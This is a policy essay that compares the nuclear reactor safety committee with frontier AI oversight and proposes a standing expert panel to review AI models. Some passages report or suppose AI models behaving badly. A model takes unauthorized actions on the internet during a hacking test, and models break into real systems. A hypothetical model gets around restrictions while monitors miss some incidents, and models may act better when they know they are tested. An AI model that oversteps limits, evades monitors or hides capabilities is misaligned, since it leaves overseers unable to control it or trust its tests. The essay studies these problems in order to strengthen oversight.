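The NRC published its own changes in the Federal Register on November 17, 2026 (91 FR 73647), six days before the order's 18-month deadline. Gayed, who welcomes the rule, describes changes to six parts of the agency's regulations. These are the main ones for the choice of cases:

| Type of work | Before the rule | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| New construction permits and operating licenses | Required by law | Still required, but with a narrower scope |
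| License renewals for existing plants | Required by NRC rules | Only if the Commission asks |
| Renewals of site permits, certified designs and manufacturing licenses | Required by NRC rules | Only if the Commission asks |
| General studies that the committee starts itself | Allowed by NRC rules | Only with the Commission's approval |

The last change is smaller than it looks, because the committee's procedures already told members to ask the Commission before taking up a problem that nobody had referred to them. But the committee can rewrite those procedures, subject to the agency's checks, which it cannot do with a regulation. Gayed also lists among the cuts a 1981 requirement that the NRC answer the committee's proposals for new rules within 90 days.

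The narrower scope could matter more for new plants. According to Gayed, the committee's reports must cover only the structures, systems and components that are significant for reactor safety. They can't cover emergency planning outside the plant, physical security, routine radiation protection, or questions about a site that don't affect safety. The committee probably couldn't make its 1966 complaint about emergency planning today. This limit may not fit the statute, which requires the committee to advise on the "hazards" of reactors, because the number of people an accident would hurt depends partly on whether they can get away in time.

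Under the rule, the committee would review the design of a factory-built reactor when the manufacturer applied for its license, and later applications for particular sites could not reopen the questions that this license had settled. This would avoid a lot of repeated work if the first review were good, but if the committee missed a flaw, the manufacturer could repeat it in every reactor it built.

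The NRC issued these changes as a direct final rule, a shortcut that agencies normally use when they expect no serious objections. The public can comment through December 17, 2026. The rule takes effect on February 1, 2027 unless the NRC receives what it judges to be "significant adverse comments," in which case it would have to withdraw the rule.

The NRC had used the slower procedure for another rule under the same order. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that the agency proposed the rule in April, received 136 separate comments, and clarified the text in response before finalizing it in October.

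### The case for choosing

In a statement that Newsroom America reprinted, Chairman Nieh defended the November rule as a way to focus the committee's expertise "where it matters most." His argument is reasonable because the committee has very little time.

The government is encouraging companies to build hundreds of reactors. Suppose they build ten identical ones a year, and each needs a construction permit and an operating license, making 20 reviews a year. Nine members working 100 days each have a total of 900 days, enough for about 16 reports at the 2023 average of 55 member-days each. Repeat reviews should be quicker. If the time per review fell as much as subcommittee time did between the two Hermes reactors, 20 reviews would take nearly 400 days. The committee would then spend 44% of its time on a design it had already reviewed, leaving less time for new ones.

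The staff also need less help with familiar reactors than they did in 1957. They have decades of experience with water-cooled plants, and the committee's earlier letters have shaped many of the rules the staff apply.

However, NRC rules already limit the repetition. When several companies apply for combined licenses for the same approved design, the committee is supposed to review only what is specific to each application, such as the site. Ending these shorter reviews would save less work than it seems, and the committee would no longer review the site.

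### The case against letting the Commission choose

Many of the reactors in development use sodium, helium or molten salt as a coolant instead of water. Bowen and colleagues compare this situation with the early years of licensing, when the staff were seeing many safety problems for the first time. Any sensible rule for selecting applications would send the first reactor of each kind to the committee, but the people applying the rule may have reasons not to do so.

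The commissioners lack the committee's range of technical knowledge, so they would probably ask the regulatory staff which applications to refer. Bowen and colleagues warn that the staff might prefer not to have the committee examine their work. Kennedy made the same objection in 1962. The staff might also sincerely believe that their analysis had settled a question, as they did about boron dilution in 2020, and see no reason to refer it.

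Another advantage of compulsory review is that nobody has to justify it. If the Commission must request each review, investors and neighbors may take a request as a sign that something could be wrong with the plant. The company would then have a good reason to lobby against the request, and a commissioner who wanted a second opinion would need to be fairly sure of finding a problem before asking.

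The commissioners have become easier to pressure. President Trump fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson without giving a cause, and other commissioners have told Congress they worry about being fired too. An earlier order, from February 2025, subjected the NRC's actions to White House review. Bowen and colleagues think the order's confidentiality rules could keep draft regulations from the committee, which normally has to discuss them in public. If the law let the Commission choose which applications to send for review, the White House might in effect make that choice.

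The NRC's treatment of reactors that another agency has already authorized could be an early test. Under the October rule, NRC reviewers can directly use the Department of Energy's or the Department of War's authorization of a demonstration reactor. Applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. But an official who wanted to avoid a committee review could argue that such a design was no longer novel, even though the committee had never seen it. A Trump administration staffer reportedly told the NRC to "rubber stamp" designs that the Department of Energy had licensed. David Wright, then the NRC's chairman, confirmed the remark to Congress and said that he had pushed back and that the agency would not do it.

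Letting the committee choose would be safer, but it would not fully solve the problem, because the Commission appoints the members and decides whether to renew their terms. Members might also choose badly, by favoring subjects that interest them or by taking on too much because they don't want to give up influence. These mistakes would be easier to spot if the committee had to publish its reasons for taking or declining each case.

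### A familiar reactor at a new site

Suppose the NRC has approved a reactor and a company has built the first one at a dry inland site. Another company now wants to build an identical reactor beside a busy river. The order and the July bill would treat its main safety questions differently:

| Question | "Truly novel or noteworthy" | All four conditions in the July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Is the unchanged design safe? | No | No, the committee has already acted on it |
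| Could an exploding barge damage the plant? | Noteworthy, if someone notices it | Doubtful, since the problem comes from the site |
| Could a flood reach the emergency power supply? | Noteworthy, if someone notices it | Perhaps, since the layout is part of the design |
| Did the company fix a flaw that the committee found earlier? | Arguably noteworthy | No, the committee has already acted on it |
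| Did operators at the first plant misread an instrument? | Noteworthy, if the report reaches the right people | Doubtful, unless the instrument's design is to blame |

The barge example is based on the committee's Grand Gulf review. The staff had nearly finished their evaluation when the committee raised the possibility of explosions on the river. If it had been the staff's job to decide whether the application contained anything noteworthy, they would probably have consulted their own evaluation and decided that the application didn't.

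Dresden 3 makes it harder to justify skipping familiar reactors. It was a copy of Dresden 2 and would have failed almost any test of novelty, yet committee members began asking about a melted core while reviewing it. They would probably have raised the question anyway with Indian Point 2. But Dresden 3 shows that reviewers can find an old problem in a familiar design, because their knowledge and concerns change between reviews.

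Three Mile Island's Unit 2 was a conventional type of reactor. If the committee had reviewed only novel designs, it might well have skipped the unit's operating license application and never made its 1976 recommendation on unlikely accidents. The NRC postponed acting on that recommendation, but the case still suggests that a reactor's novelty is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

### A short look at every application

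Someone has to read an application to find out whether it contains anything noteworthy. A panel could keep this work small by giving two members five days each to read every application, then deciding which ones need a full review. Bowen and colleagues similarly suggest that the staff and the committee meet early to discuss whether a review is worthwhile, with the committee making the final decision.

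For the 20 repeat applications in the earlier example, this first look would take 200 member-days. If one application in six then needed a review of about 20 days, roughly the length of a repeat review at the Hermes rate, the total would be about 266 days, a third less than reviewing all 20. This reduction would mostly disappear if members reopened the whole design in each of these cases, so they would have to stick to the question that prompted the review.

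Applicants could make the first look easier by listing how their plant differs from the one the committee reviewed before, much as the October rule requires for demonstration reactors. The list should include what operators have learned at the earlier plant. Otherwise, the people reviewing the next reactor of the same type could again miss an event like the one at Davis-Besse.

The panel could also test its judgment by fully reviewing a few applications drawn at random from those it had decided to skip. If one skipped application in six had a problem worth a recommendation, and a full review always found it, ten random reviews would have an 84% chance of finding at least one such problem. The panel would also learn what full reviews find in applications that looked routine, which would provide some of the comparison that has been missing since 1957.

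## Who reviews frontier AI models now

No American law requires a panel of outside experts to review a frontier AI model before its developer releases it. Developers test their own models and publish some of the results. Government offices in Washington and London test some models by agreement, and a few private organizations examine a developer's safety case when the developer lets them. The European Union has a panel of scientists with the legal power to issue warnings, but it has no duty to review every model.

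### Washington's "voluntary" framework

In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that its new Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" for the most advanced models. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), developers would give the government access to these models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement."

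Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to a related model, Fable. The Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable, but in practice Anthropic had to withdraw both models and did not restore them until July 1. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. The government had vetted these partners, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

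The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that these steps together amount to licensing. Other developers have now seen what can happen to a company that the government wants to stop. A company that waits for the government's approval before a launch is in much the same position as one that waits for a license. Legally, though, the steps may not amount to licensing, because the order requires nobody to take part, OpenAI agreed to the request, and export controls are a separate power.

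The review of frontier models lacks the protections that usually come with a license. A reactor company applies under published rules and gets a written decision, which opponents can challenge, as the unions did in Detroit. The administration reportedly finished the AI framework in early August but did not publish it. In mid-October, Conner's open questions still included which models the framework covered and who had access to it. Heath (2026) had already objected in June, in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, that the order relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking. Outsiders can't tell what, if anything, the government learned about GPT-5.6 between June 26 and July 8.

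### Government testers in the US and Britain

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The department renamed it in June 2025 and made it the industry's main contact for voluntary testing. It concentrates on dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. The department also told it to guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation, so CAISI, like the AEC, must both examine an industry and help it. The conflict is milder than the AEC's because CAISI does not license anything.

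CAISI can test some frontier models without the developer's permission because anyone can download them, an advantage the AEC's staff never had. In 2025, for example, it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For a model that stays on the developer's own computers, CAISI depends on what the developer agrees to show it.

The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government also founded in 2023, is in a similar position. It is part of the government's science and technology department, and it tests unreleased models by agreement with their developers. It publishes some of its results. Last summer, on August 4, it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during a hacking test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The testers had deliberately given the model internet access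 and were running it without its usual safeguards against hacking. A few days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed three cases in which its models broke into real computer systems after a mistake in an outside evaluator's test environment let them reach the internet.

In both cases the test created the hazard, as a test had at the EBR-I reactor in 1955. The institute deserves credit for publishing what happened. But the people who described the accident had also designed the test, and no standing body was responsible for checking their account.

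### The European Union's scientific panel

Article 68 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to select a scientific panel of experts who are independent of AI developers. In 2025 the Commission adopted procedural rules for the panel and invited applications for up to 60 places, four times the reactor committee's maximum.

The panel's main power is the "qualified alert" in Article 90. If the panel has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at the European level, it can send a reasoned warning to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. It can also send an alert if it suspects that a model meets the act's criteria for "systemic risk," a class with stricter duties. The Commission may then demand documents from the developer or evaluate the model itself, but an alert does not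 oblige it to. The act does not require anyone to publish the alert.

Unlike the reactor committee, the panel needs no permission to raise a problem on its own initiative. However, it has to suspect a problem first, and it does not routinely receive a file on each new model. To get information from a developer, members must ask the European Commission to request it.

The reactor committee came across boron dilution at NuScale and the molten core question at Dresden 3 during routine reviews of applications. A panel that reviews an application only when it suspects a problem would probably have missed both.

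The European Commission can also appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf. This would use their expertise, but they would then be testers, so someone else would have to review their findings.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The most detailed public reviews of a frontier developer come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. One, from October 2026, covers misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

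Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes the 186-page August report. Because of the recent hacking incidents, the company raised its estimate from "very low" to "low" for the risk that a model would tamper with the systems or decisions of an organization using it. It also disclosed Model 2, an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5 that its staff already "heavily used."

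Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its case on misalignment into eight claims. Most of them serve one of three arguments:

- The models probably do not have strong abilities that they are hiding.
- Severe misalignment that Anthropic has not noticed is unlikely.
- If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop it.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and put much less trust in the safeguards or in the training meant to align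 the models.

The reactor committee similarly accepted Dresden 2 because it was far from any large city, not because members were sure of the pressure vessel. But a reactor stays where it's built, while AI models keep getting more capable, so METR's main reason for agreeing may not hold for long.

The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment," and they were not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. The same methods might therefore have led to a reassuring conclusion even if the models had been dangerous.

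Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication. But some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and readers cannot examine those examples.

The review appeared on October 20, about three months after the date its conclusion applies to. By then Anthropic's staff had been using Model 2 for at least two months. The reactor committee, by contrast, reports before a plant starts running.

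METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed a different part of Anthropic's February report, on whether Anthropic's models could automate research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small and the questions were crude, and it noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. From the report alone, METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

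### More access and more redactions

No rule determines what METR may see, so its access has varied. METR saw the unredacted draft and an internal review, and interviewed staff, for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A year later, the misalignment review was based on a single document. When METR examined several developers for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, any of them could withdraw partway through for any reason.

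In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team much wider access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this access "employee-like" and links it to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The team's six members can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to a Japanese news report by Kanehiro Akinai (2026). They also have company hardware and office space, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

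On November 5, METR published two results of a high-access investigation. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. In August, Anthropic had written that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its progress, though it was less confident of this than before.

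Little of this evidence reaches the public. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect confidential information that could speed up competitors. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and list the important kinds of evidence it was not allowed to discuss. The November assessment drew on far more material than the October review, which had no redactions but relied on one document. The reactor committee faces the same difficulty with trade secrets, but its members don't depend on the applicant for access to secret files.

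Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic could not take away. METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to decline an audit. I find the criticism of METR's authority hard to answer, but the criticism of its independence is weaker, since METR has published conclusions that Anthropic must have disliked. The 1957 reactor committee also included people who earned their living from the AEC, but the reactor companies could not choose or dismiss its members.

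### Who checks the testers

The table compares these reviewers with the reactor committee as it worked before the changes of November 2026.

| Reviewer | Legal basis | Covers every case? | Access | Publication | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor committee | 1957 law | Yes, for power reactors | Application, staff evaluation, questions to both sides | Required for reports on applications | The staff, by custom |
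| US framework | Executive order | Unclear | Models before release | The framework itself is secret | Developers, in practice |
| CAISI | Voluntary agreements | No | What developers offer, and downloadable models | Some evaluations | Nobody |
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary agreements | No | What developers offer, and downloadable models | Some results | Nobody |
| EU scientific panel | AI Act | No | Through the European Commission | Not required for alerts | Nobody, but an alert can start an investigation |
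| METR | Agreement with the developer | No | From one document to employee-like access | Yes, sometimes with heavy redactions | Nobody |

CAISI and the UK institute do roughly the work of the NRC's regulatory staff, because they run tests and interpret the results. No country appears to have a standing body that reviews the findings of its government's AI testers, as the reactor committee reviews the staff's. The EU panel comes closest, since its members are outsiders whose role is set in law, but the act does not require them to review each evaluation by the AI Office. METR mostly examines a developer's own argument, so its role is closer to the regulatory staff's than to the committee's.

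Publishing evidence could partly replace review by a second body. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Developers' claims are too vague for anyone to verify, so in her view evaluators should first produce evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Outside scientists could then judge both evaluators and developers, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. The argument is good but depends on the evidence being public, and six weeks later Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence in METR's assessment. If developers have sound reasons for secrecy, only a second reviewer with the same access could check METR's judgment.

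Most recent proposals are based on institutions other than the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for evaluators inside every frontier company, citing the supervisors whom regulators sometimes station in banks. Gyges objects that a bank supervisor has government authority, which METR lacks. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, call for independently auditable limits on how companies develop and release frontier models.

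Conner wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Conner's article for the Center for American Progress does not mention the reactor committee or propose an expert panel. Under the law Conner proposes, a judge could ask whether the president had followed the rules, but would have no technical body to consult when the developer and the government's testers disagreed about what a model could do.

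## How a standing review panel for frontier AI could work

A standing review panel could give that judge a technical opinion. It would be a permanent group of outside experts that reviews every case in a defined class, as the reactor committee does. Its members would read the developer's safety case and the government testers' findings, question both sides, and publish their advice before anyone decided what the developer could do with the model. No country appears to have tried this for AI, so the recommendations below are inferences from the reactor committee's record.

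Companies take the reactor committee's letters seriously because the NRC, which the committee advises, can refuse a license. No American agency has a clear power of that kind over AI models, so an AI panel would have no comparable agency to advise. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law that would create such a power. His five principles cover risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside each company, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier in general. Under the enforcement passage quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public." Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that this comes close to a license to train. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for such decisions,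 and a panel could be part of it.

### What would trigger a review

| Trigger | Closest reactor equivalent | Difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Construction permit | Nobody knows yet what the model will be able to do |
| First wide use inside the company | Operating license | The company already has to run the model to test it |
| Public release | None | Employees may have used the model for months |
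| Major update | License amendment | No natural line separates major from minor |

The main review should come before wide internal use, because a panel that waited for a release might never see some of the strongest models. Anthropic's staff were heavily using Model 2 while it was still unreleased. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic now consider the strongest models inside those companies too dangerous to release.

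At the start of training, the panel would need only a short plan stating which tests the developer would run during the run and which results would make it stop training. A fuller review at that point would repeat the problem at Detroit, where the AEC approved a reactor before the evidence existed. At release, members could focus on what had changed since the first review, including who would get access.

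The law also has to define a frontier model. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) describes a draft bill that would set the threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) in a training run. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objected that this would eventually cover much smaller startups. This is a fair objection to any fixed threshold, because if computing became 30% cheaper each year, a training run of that size would cost about a sixth as much after five years. A better rule might use computing power only to decide who files a one-page notice, and require a review if the model matches the previous year's best models on agreed tests.

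Reviewing every update could overwhelm the panel, as license amendments threatened to overwhelm the reactor committee before 1962. But small changes can matter, as the loose part in the Detroit reactor showed. Developers could file a list of changes to the model, its tools and its safeguards, and the panel could pick the ones worth examining.

As with reactor applications, the panel should look briefly at every filing and decide for itself which ones to review fully. It should also fully review a few "minor" updates at random, because a developer might split one large change into several small ones.

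### Finding members without a stake in the labs

Baig, Joren and Benton recruited ten AI safety researchers from one fellowship program and one independent research center for *TASTE*, their August 2026 study of expert judgment. The recruits had six months to four years of experience in the field. A panel recruited the same way would have members who know the subject, but most would also know each other, and they may hope to work for the companies they review.

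The 1957 reactor committee, which included chemical engineers and an insurance man, is a partial model for staffing an AI panel. A panel of 15 could have five specialists in frontier models and ten people from computer security, biology, statistics, accident investigation and similar fields. Members would have to sell any shares in AI developers and sit out reviews of a company they had worked for in the previous two years. Even if each of the five specialists had recently left a different developer, four could still take part in any review of one of those companies.

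Several bodies should share the appointments, unlike those to the reactor committee, which the Commission makes alone. The AI agency could choose a third of the members, congressional leaders of both parties another third, and a scientific academy the rest. The law could set a minimum of 12 members and give each a single six-year term. Ten of the 15 seats would open during a four-year presidency, but an agency under the president's control would fill only three or four of them.

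### What the members would see

Members would need the records of individual tests as well as the safety case and the testers' findings. Summaries can hide a weak experiment, as METR found when it looked at how Anthropic had counted the responses to its staff survey.

Members shouldn't run most of the tests themselves. They would each serve only about 100 days a year, which doesn't leave enough time, and they would end up reviewing their own work. They should be able to ask the testers to repeat a test or run a different one, much as the reactor committee asked for oscillator experiments in 1956.

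Secrecy is a harder problem because the best evidence may include training methods that competitors would want, or instructions that would help someone attack a computer network. Members could read such material on government premises and face the same penalties as government employees if they leaked it. Access should be a condition of using the model rather than left to the developer's discretion.

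### Judging a model without design criteria

An AI panel could ask for "reasonable assurance" and rely on its members' judgment, as the reactor committee does, but a company would then have trouble predicting what would satisfy the panel.

Amodei now prefers capability thresholds, according to Parekh. A model that crossed one could go ahead only if its safety and security had improved to match. Companies could plan for such a rule, and it would reward better safeguards, but somebody would still have to decide whether a safeguard is good enough. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, expects disputes over these decisions because the science of risk assessment is immature. He would rather limit the computing power companies use for AI research, though he still thinks the government should be able to block a model.

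The panel could instead ask whether a new model is much riskier than the last one. This question is easier to answer, but it allows risk to increase gradually. If each model were 10% riskier than the one before, the risk would nearly double after seven models.

Whichever standard Congress chose, the experts might disagree about how to apply it. Baig and colleagues provide some evidence of how much. In their study, researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals for AI safety research from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. The study measured how often researchers who had not discussed a proposal together preferred the same one of two proposals, which would happen about 50% of the time by chance.

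| Judgments | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| The 92 pairs in the final test | 77% |

Discussion alone did not help. After discussion, agreement was clearly above chance only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where a researcher was strongly confident in the revised judgment. The 77% is higher still because the final test kept only pairs that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. The best AI model, Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, and the other models did no better than chance. So a panel can't yet delegate this kind of judgment to a model.

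A panel could judge proposals better than the 53% agreement between researchers suggests. If one proposal in each pair really was better and the researchers made their mistakes independently, 53% agreement would mean that each was right about 62% of the time, and a majority of five would be right about 72% of the time. But people who trained in the same places tend to make the same mistakes, so a real panel would gain less from voting.

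In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know about earlier work. These were easy to fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about how AI systems behave, and 21% from different views of what makes research valuable. A panel could argue about these last two kinds for days without settling them.

The study is only indirect evidence about a panel. The researchers had about six minutes per proposal for their first scores, while panel members would have weeks and could ask for more tests. The researchers also judged research plans rather than evidence about a finished model, and agreement does not prove anyone was right. Still, it would be unwise to treat a panel's unanimous letter as a measurement.

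### What the panel publishes and who must answer

Each letter should give the vote and each member's confidence in the main conclusion, which the Detroit letter left out. It should also list the kinds of evidence the panel withheld and explain why. The developer could ask for redactions, but the panel would decide, subject to a quick appeal to a court.

An AI panel will probably encounter problems that affect every developer, such as monitoring systems that models can evade. The law should require the panel to publish its general letters on such problems too, so that no agency could have one held back, as the AEC did with the letter on molten cores.

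The regulatory staff took 1.4 months on average to answer the committee's letters on combined licenses. An AI developer could train a new version in that time. The developer and the testers should each have ten days to reply in writing, and the agency should explain any decision that goes against the panel's advice. If the agency lets a model go ahead with a problem unsolved, it should set a date when the permission expires. Otherwise, the problem could stay open for years, as many of the reactor committee's generic issues did.

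### Thirty days or ninety

| Period | Length | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| US framework | Up to 30 days | The government has access to a model before release |
| Anthropic's own waiting period | 14 days | The company does not use a new model to improve later ones |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days at first | The same limit for every frontier developer |
| Reactor committee, Hermes 2 | 1.4 months (43 days) | The committee reviews the staff's nearly finished evaluation |
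| Reactor committee, Hermes | 3.1 months (94 days) | The committee reviews the staff's nearly finished evaluation |

The reactor figures leave out the staff's own work. Judging by the dates Bowen and colleagues give, the staff had already spent about 14 months on Hermes and nearly nine on Hermes 2 when the measured period began. The 30 days have to cover all the work, including the testing. If panel members got the testers' draft four weeks before their meeting, as the reactor committee does for topical reports, the testers would have two days to test the model.

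A panel could work faster than the reactor committee, since much of the committee's time passes between meetings. Subcommittee meetings on Hermes 2 totaled only about 19 hours. Sixty to 90 days would allow one round of tests and one careful review, if members met as soon as the evidence was ready. Thirty days would probably be enough only for a minor update.

The wait Amodei proposed would stop a company from using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and an agency could extend it. He did not propose it as a review period, and it would not by itself require anyone to examine the model, but a panel could review the model during the wait.

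Critics mostly think the delays are too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the voluntary 14 days absurdly inadequate. He assumes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach a dangerous level, and six waits of 14 days total only 84 days. Lifland likes the idea of waiting periods but wants longer ones. In his model, a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. He describes both estimates as highly uncertain.

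### A hypothetical model

Suppose a developer finishes training a model and wants 2,000 employees to use it as an office and programming assistant. The panel has 15 members, and the law allows 75 days for the review.

| Days | Work | Member-days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Two members take a first look at the developer's safety case | 10 |
| 6 to 35 | Government testers examine the model while six members read the file and send questions | 18 |
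| 36 to 56 | The six members study the testers' draft and ask for more tests | 30 |
| 57 to 58 | They question the developer and the testers | 12 |
| 59 to 63 | The lead member drafts a letter, and all 15 members read the evidence and vote | 35 |
| 64 to 75 | The developer and testers reply, members check the replies, and the agency decides | 5 |

The total is 110 member-days, twice the reactor committee's average per report in 2023.

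The testers give the model 400 office tasks, and in six of them it gets around a restriction instead of stopping. The developer's monitoring system catches five of the six, so the safety case gives the monitor's success rate as 83%. A statistician on the panel notices that a sample of six is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 36% to more than 99%. If employees gave the model 10,000 tasks a day and it got around restrictions at the same rate, there would be 150 incidents a day, and the monitor might miss anywhere from fewer than one to 96 of them.

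The panel asks for 60 more incidents, which the testers produce by giving the model harder restrictions. The monitor catches 54 of them, or 90%. The plausible range is about 79% to 96%, so the monitor would miss between 6 and 31 incidents a day. The letter would have to include the caveat that the harder cases may not resemble ordinary ones.

The panel votes 11 to 4 to advise the agency to allow ordinary office work but keep the model away from the systems that train and monitor other models. The minority opposes any wide use until the monitor improves. The agency follows the majority and sets a six-month limit, after which the developer must show new results from actual use. The developer and the testers had acted honestly but concluded too much from a small sample, and a second reader noticed in time to get a better one.

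### How many models a year

A chart by Baig and colleagues lists 19 models from eight developers, released between October 2025 and August 2026, which suggests roughly 20 a year. The chart is incomplete because the researchers chose which models to test and could not include unreleased ones. But a panel might review three of the 19 together, since they were all versions of GPT-5.6.

Suppose each new model needs 110 member-days of review and has two major updates a year, which need 20 member-days each. General problems and standards take another 150 a year. The yearly total is then 150 member-days per model, plus 150. The last column shows what happens if the panel takes a first look at everything but fully reviews only a quarter of the new models and a quarter of the updates. The first look takes ten member-days for a model and one for an update.

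| New models a year | Review everything | Review a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 750 days (8 members) | 338 days (4 members) |
| 8 | 1,350 days (14 members) | 526 days (6 members) |
| 20 | 3,150 days (32 members) | 1,090 days (11 members) |
| 40 | 6,150 days (62 members) | 2,030 days (21 members) |

If each member works 100 days a year, a panel of 15 has 1,500 days, enough to fully review nine models and their updates. With 20 models a year, the panel would have to choose what to review, and with 40, even a selective panel would need more members. The smallest numbers in the table are too low, because four people could not cover all the subjects.

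Reviews could also bunch together. With 20 full reviews a year and 75 days for each, an average of about four would be under way at once. If several developers finished models in the same month, the panel would have to delay some reviews or do them less well.

### Where the reactor comparison breaks down

A reactor's design is largely fixed when the NRC approves it, and later changes may need an amendment. An AI developer can change a model's instructions, tools and safeguards in an afternoon. The agency's permission should therefore cover a particular version of the model, with particular safeguards and uses, and should expire.

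Engineers could also calculate much of what a reactor would do. The formula in the 1955 Geneva paper gives the heat left in the fuel a day after shutdown, but there is no equivalent for the chance that a model will deceive its users. Reactors were harder to predict in the committee's early decades. In 1956 its members did not know whether heat would strengthen the chain reaction at Detroit, and ten years later nobody could show how to stop a molten core. Reviewing a frontier model today is more like reviewing the Detroit reactor than the tenth copy of a familiar plant.

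A more serious difference is that testing may not show how a model behaves in use. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 sessions, testers need about 30,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In a service with a million sessions a day, it would happen about 100 times daily. Unlike a reactor, a model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would, in which case running more tests of the same kind won't help. A panel would need records of how the model behaved in real work, which is another reason to let permissions expire.

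A reactor stays off until its operator has a license, but a model has to run before anyone can test it. The panel's review therefore can't come before the first use, though it can limit how widely a company uses the model. Some of the hazards come from the tests themselves, as the accidental break-ins during Anthropic's evaluations showed.

A flaw can also spread faster in AI models than in reactors. Thousands of copies of a model can have the same flaw on the day of release, whereas a utility needs years to build a second reactor. A developer can switch off a model on its own computers much faster than a utility can rebuild a plant, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, so for downloadable models the review before release matters most.

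### Would the money be better spent on testers?

The best argument for a panel is that testers and developers can miss the same problem. NuScale and the regulatory staff had worked on the small reactor's design for years before the committee's meetings drew attention to boron dilution. More testers might not have noticed it, because they would have followed the same plan. A panel also tells the public when experts disagree, which an agency has little reason to do.

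A standing panel would be fairly cheap. At the reactor committee's 2023 rates, 15 members and 23 support staff would cost about $5.7 million a year. AI experts might want higher pay, and protecting developers' secrets would add to the cost.

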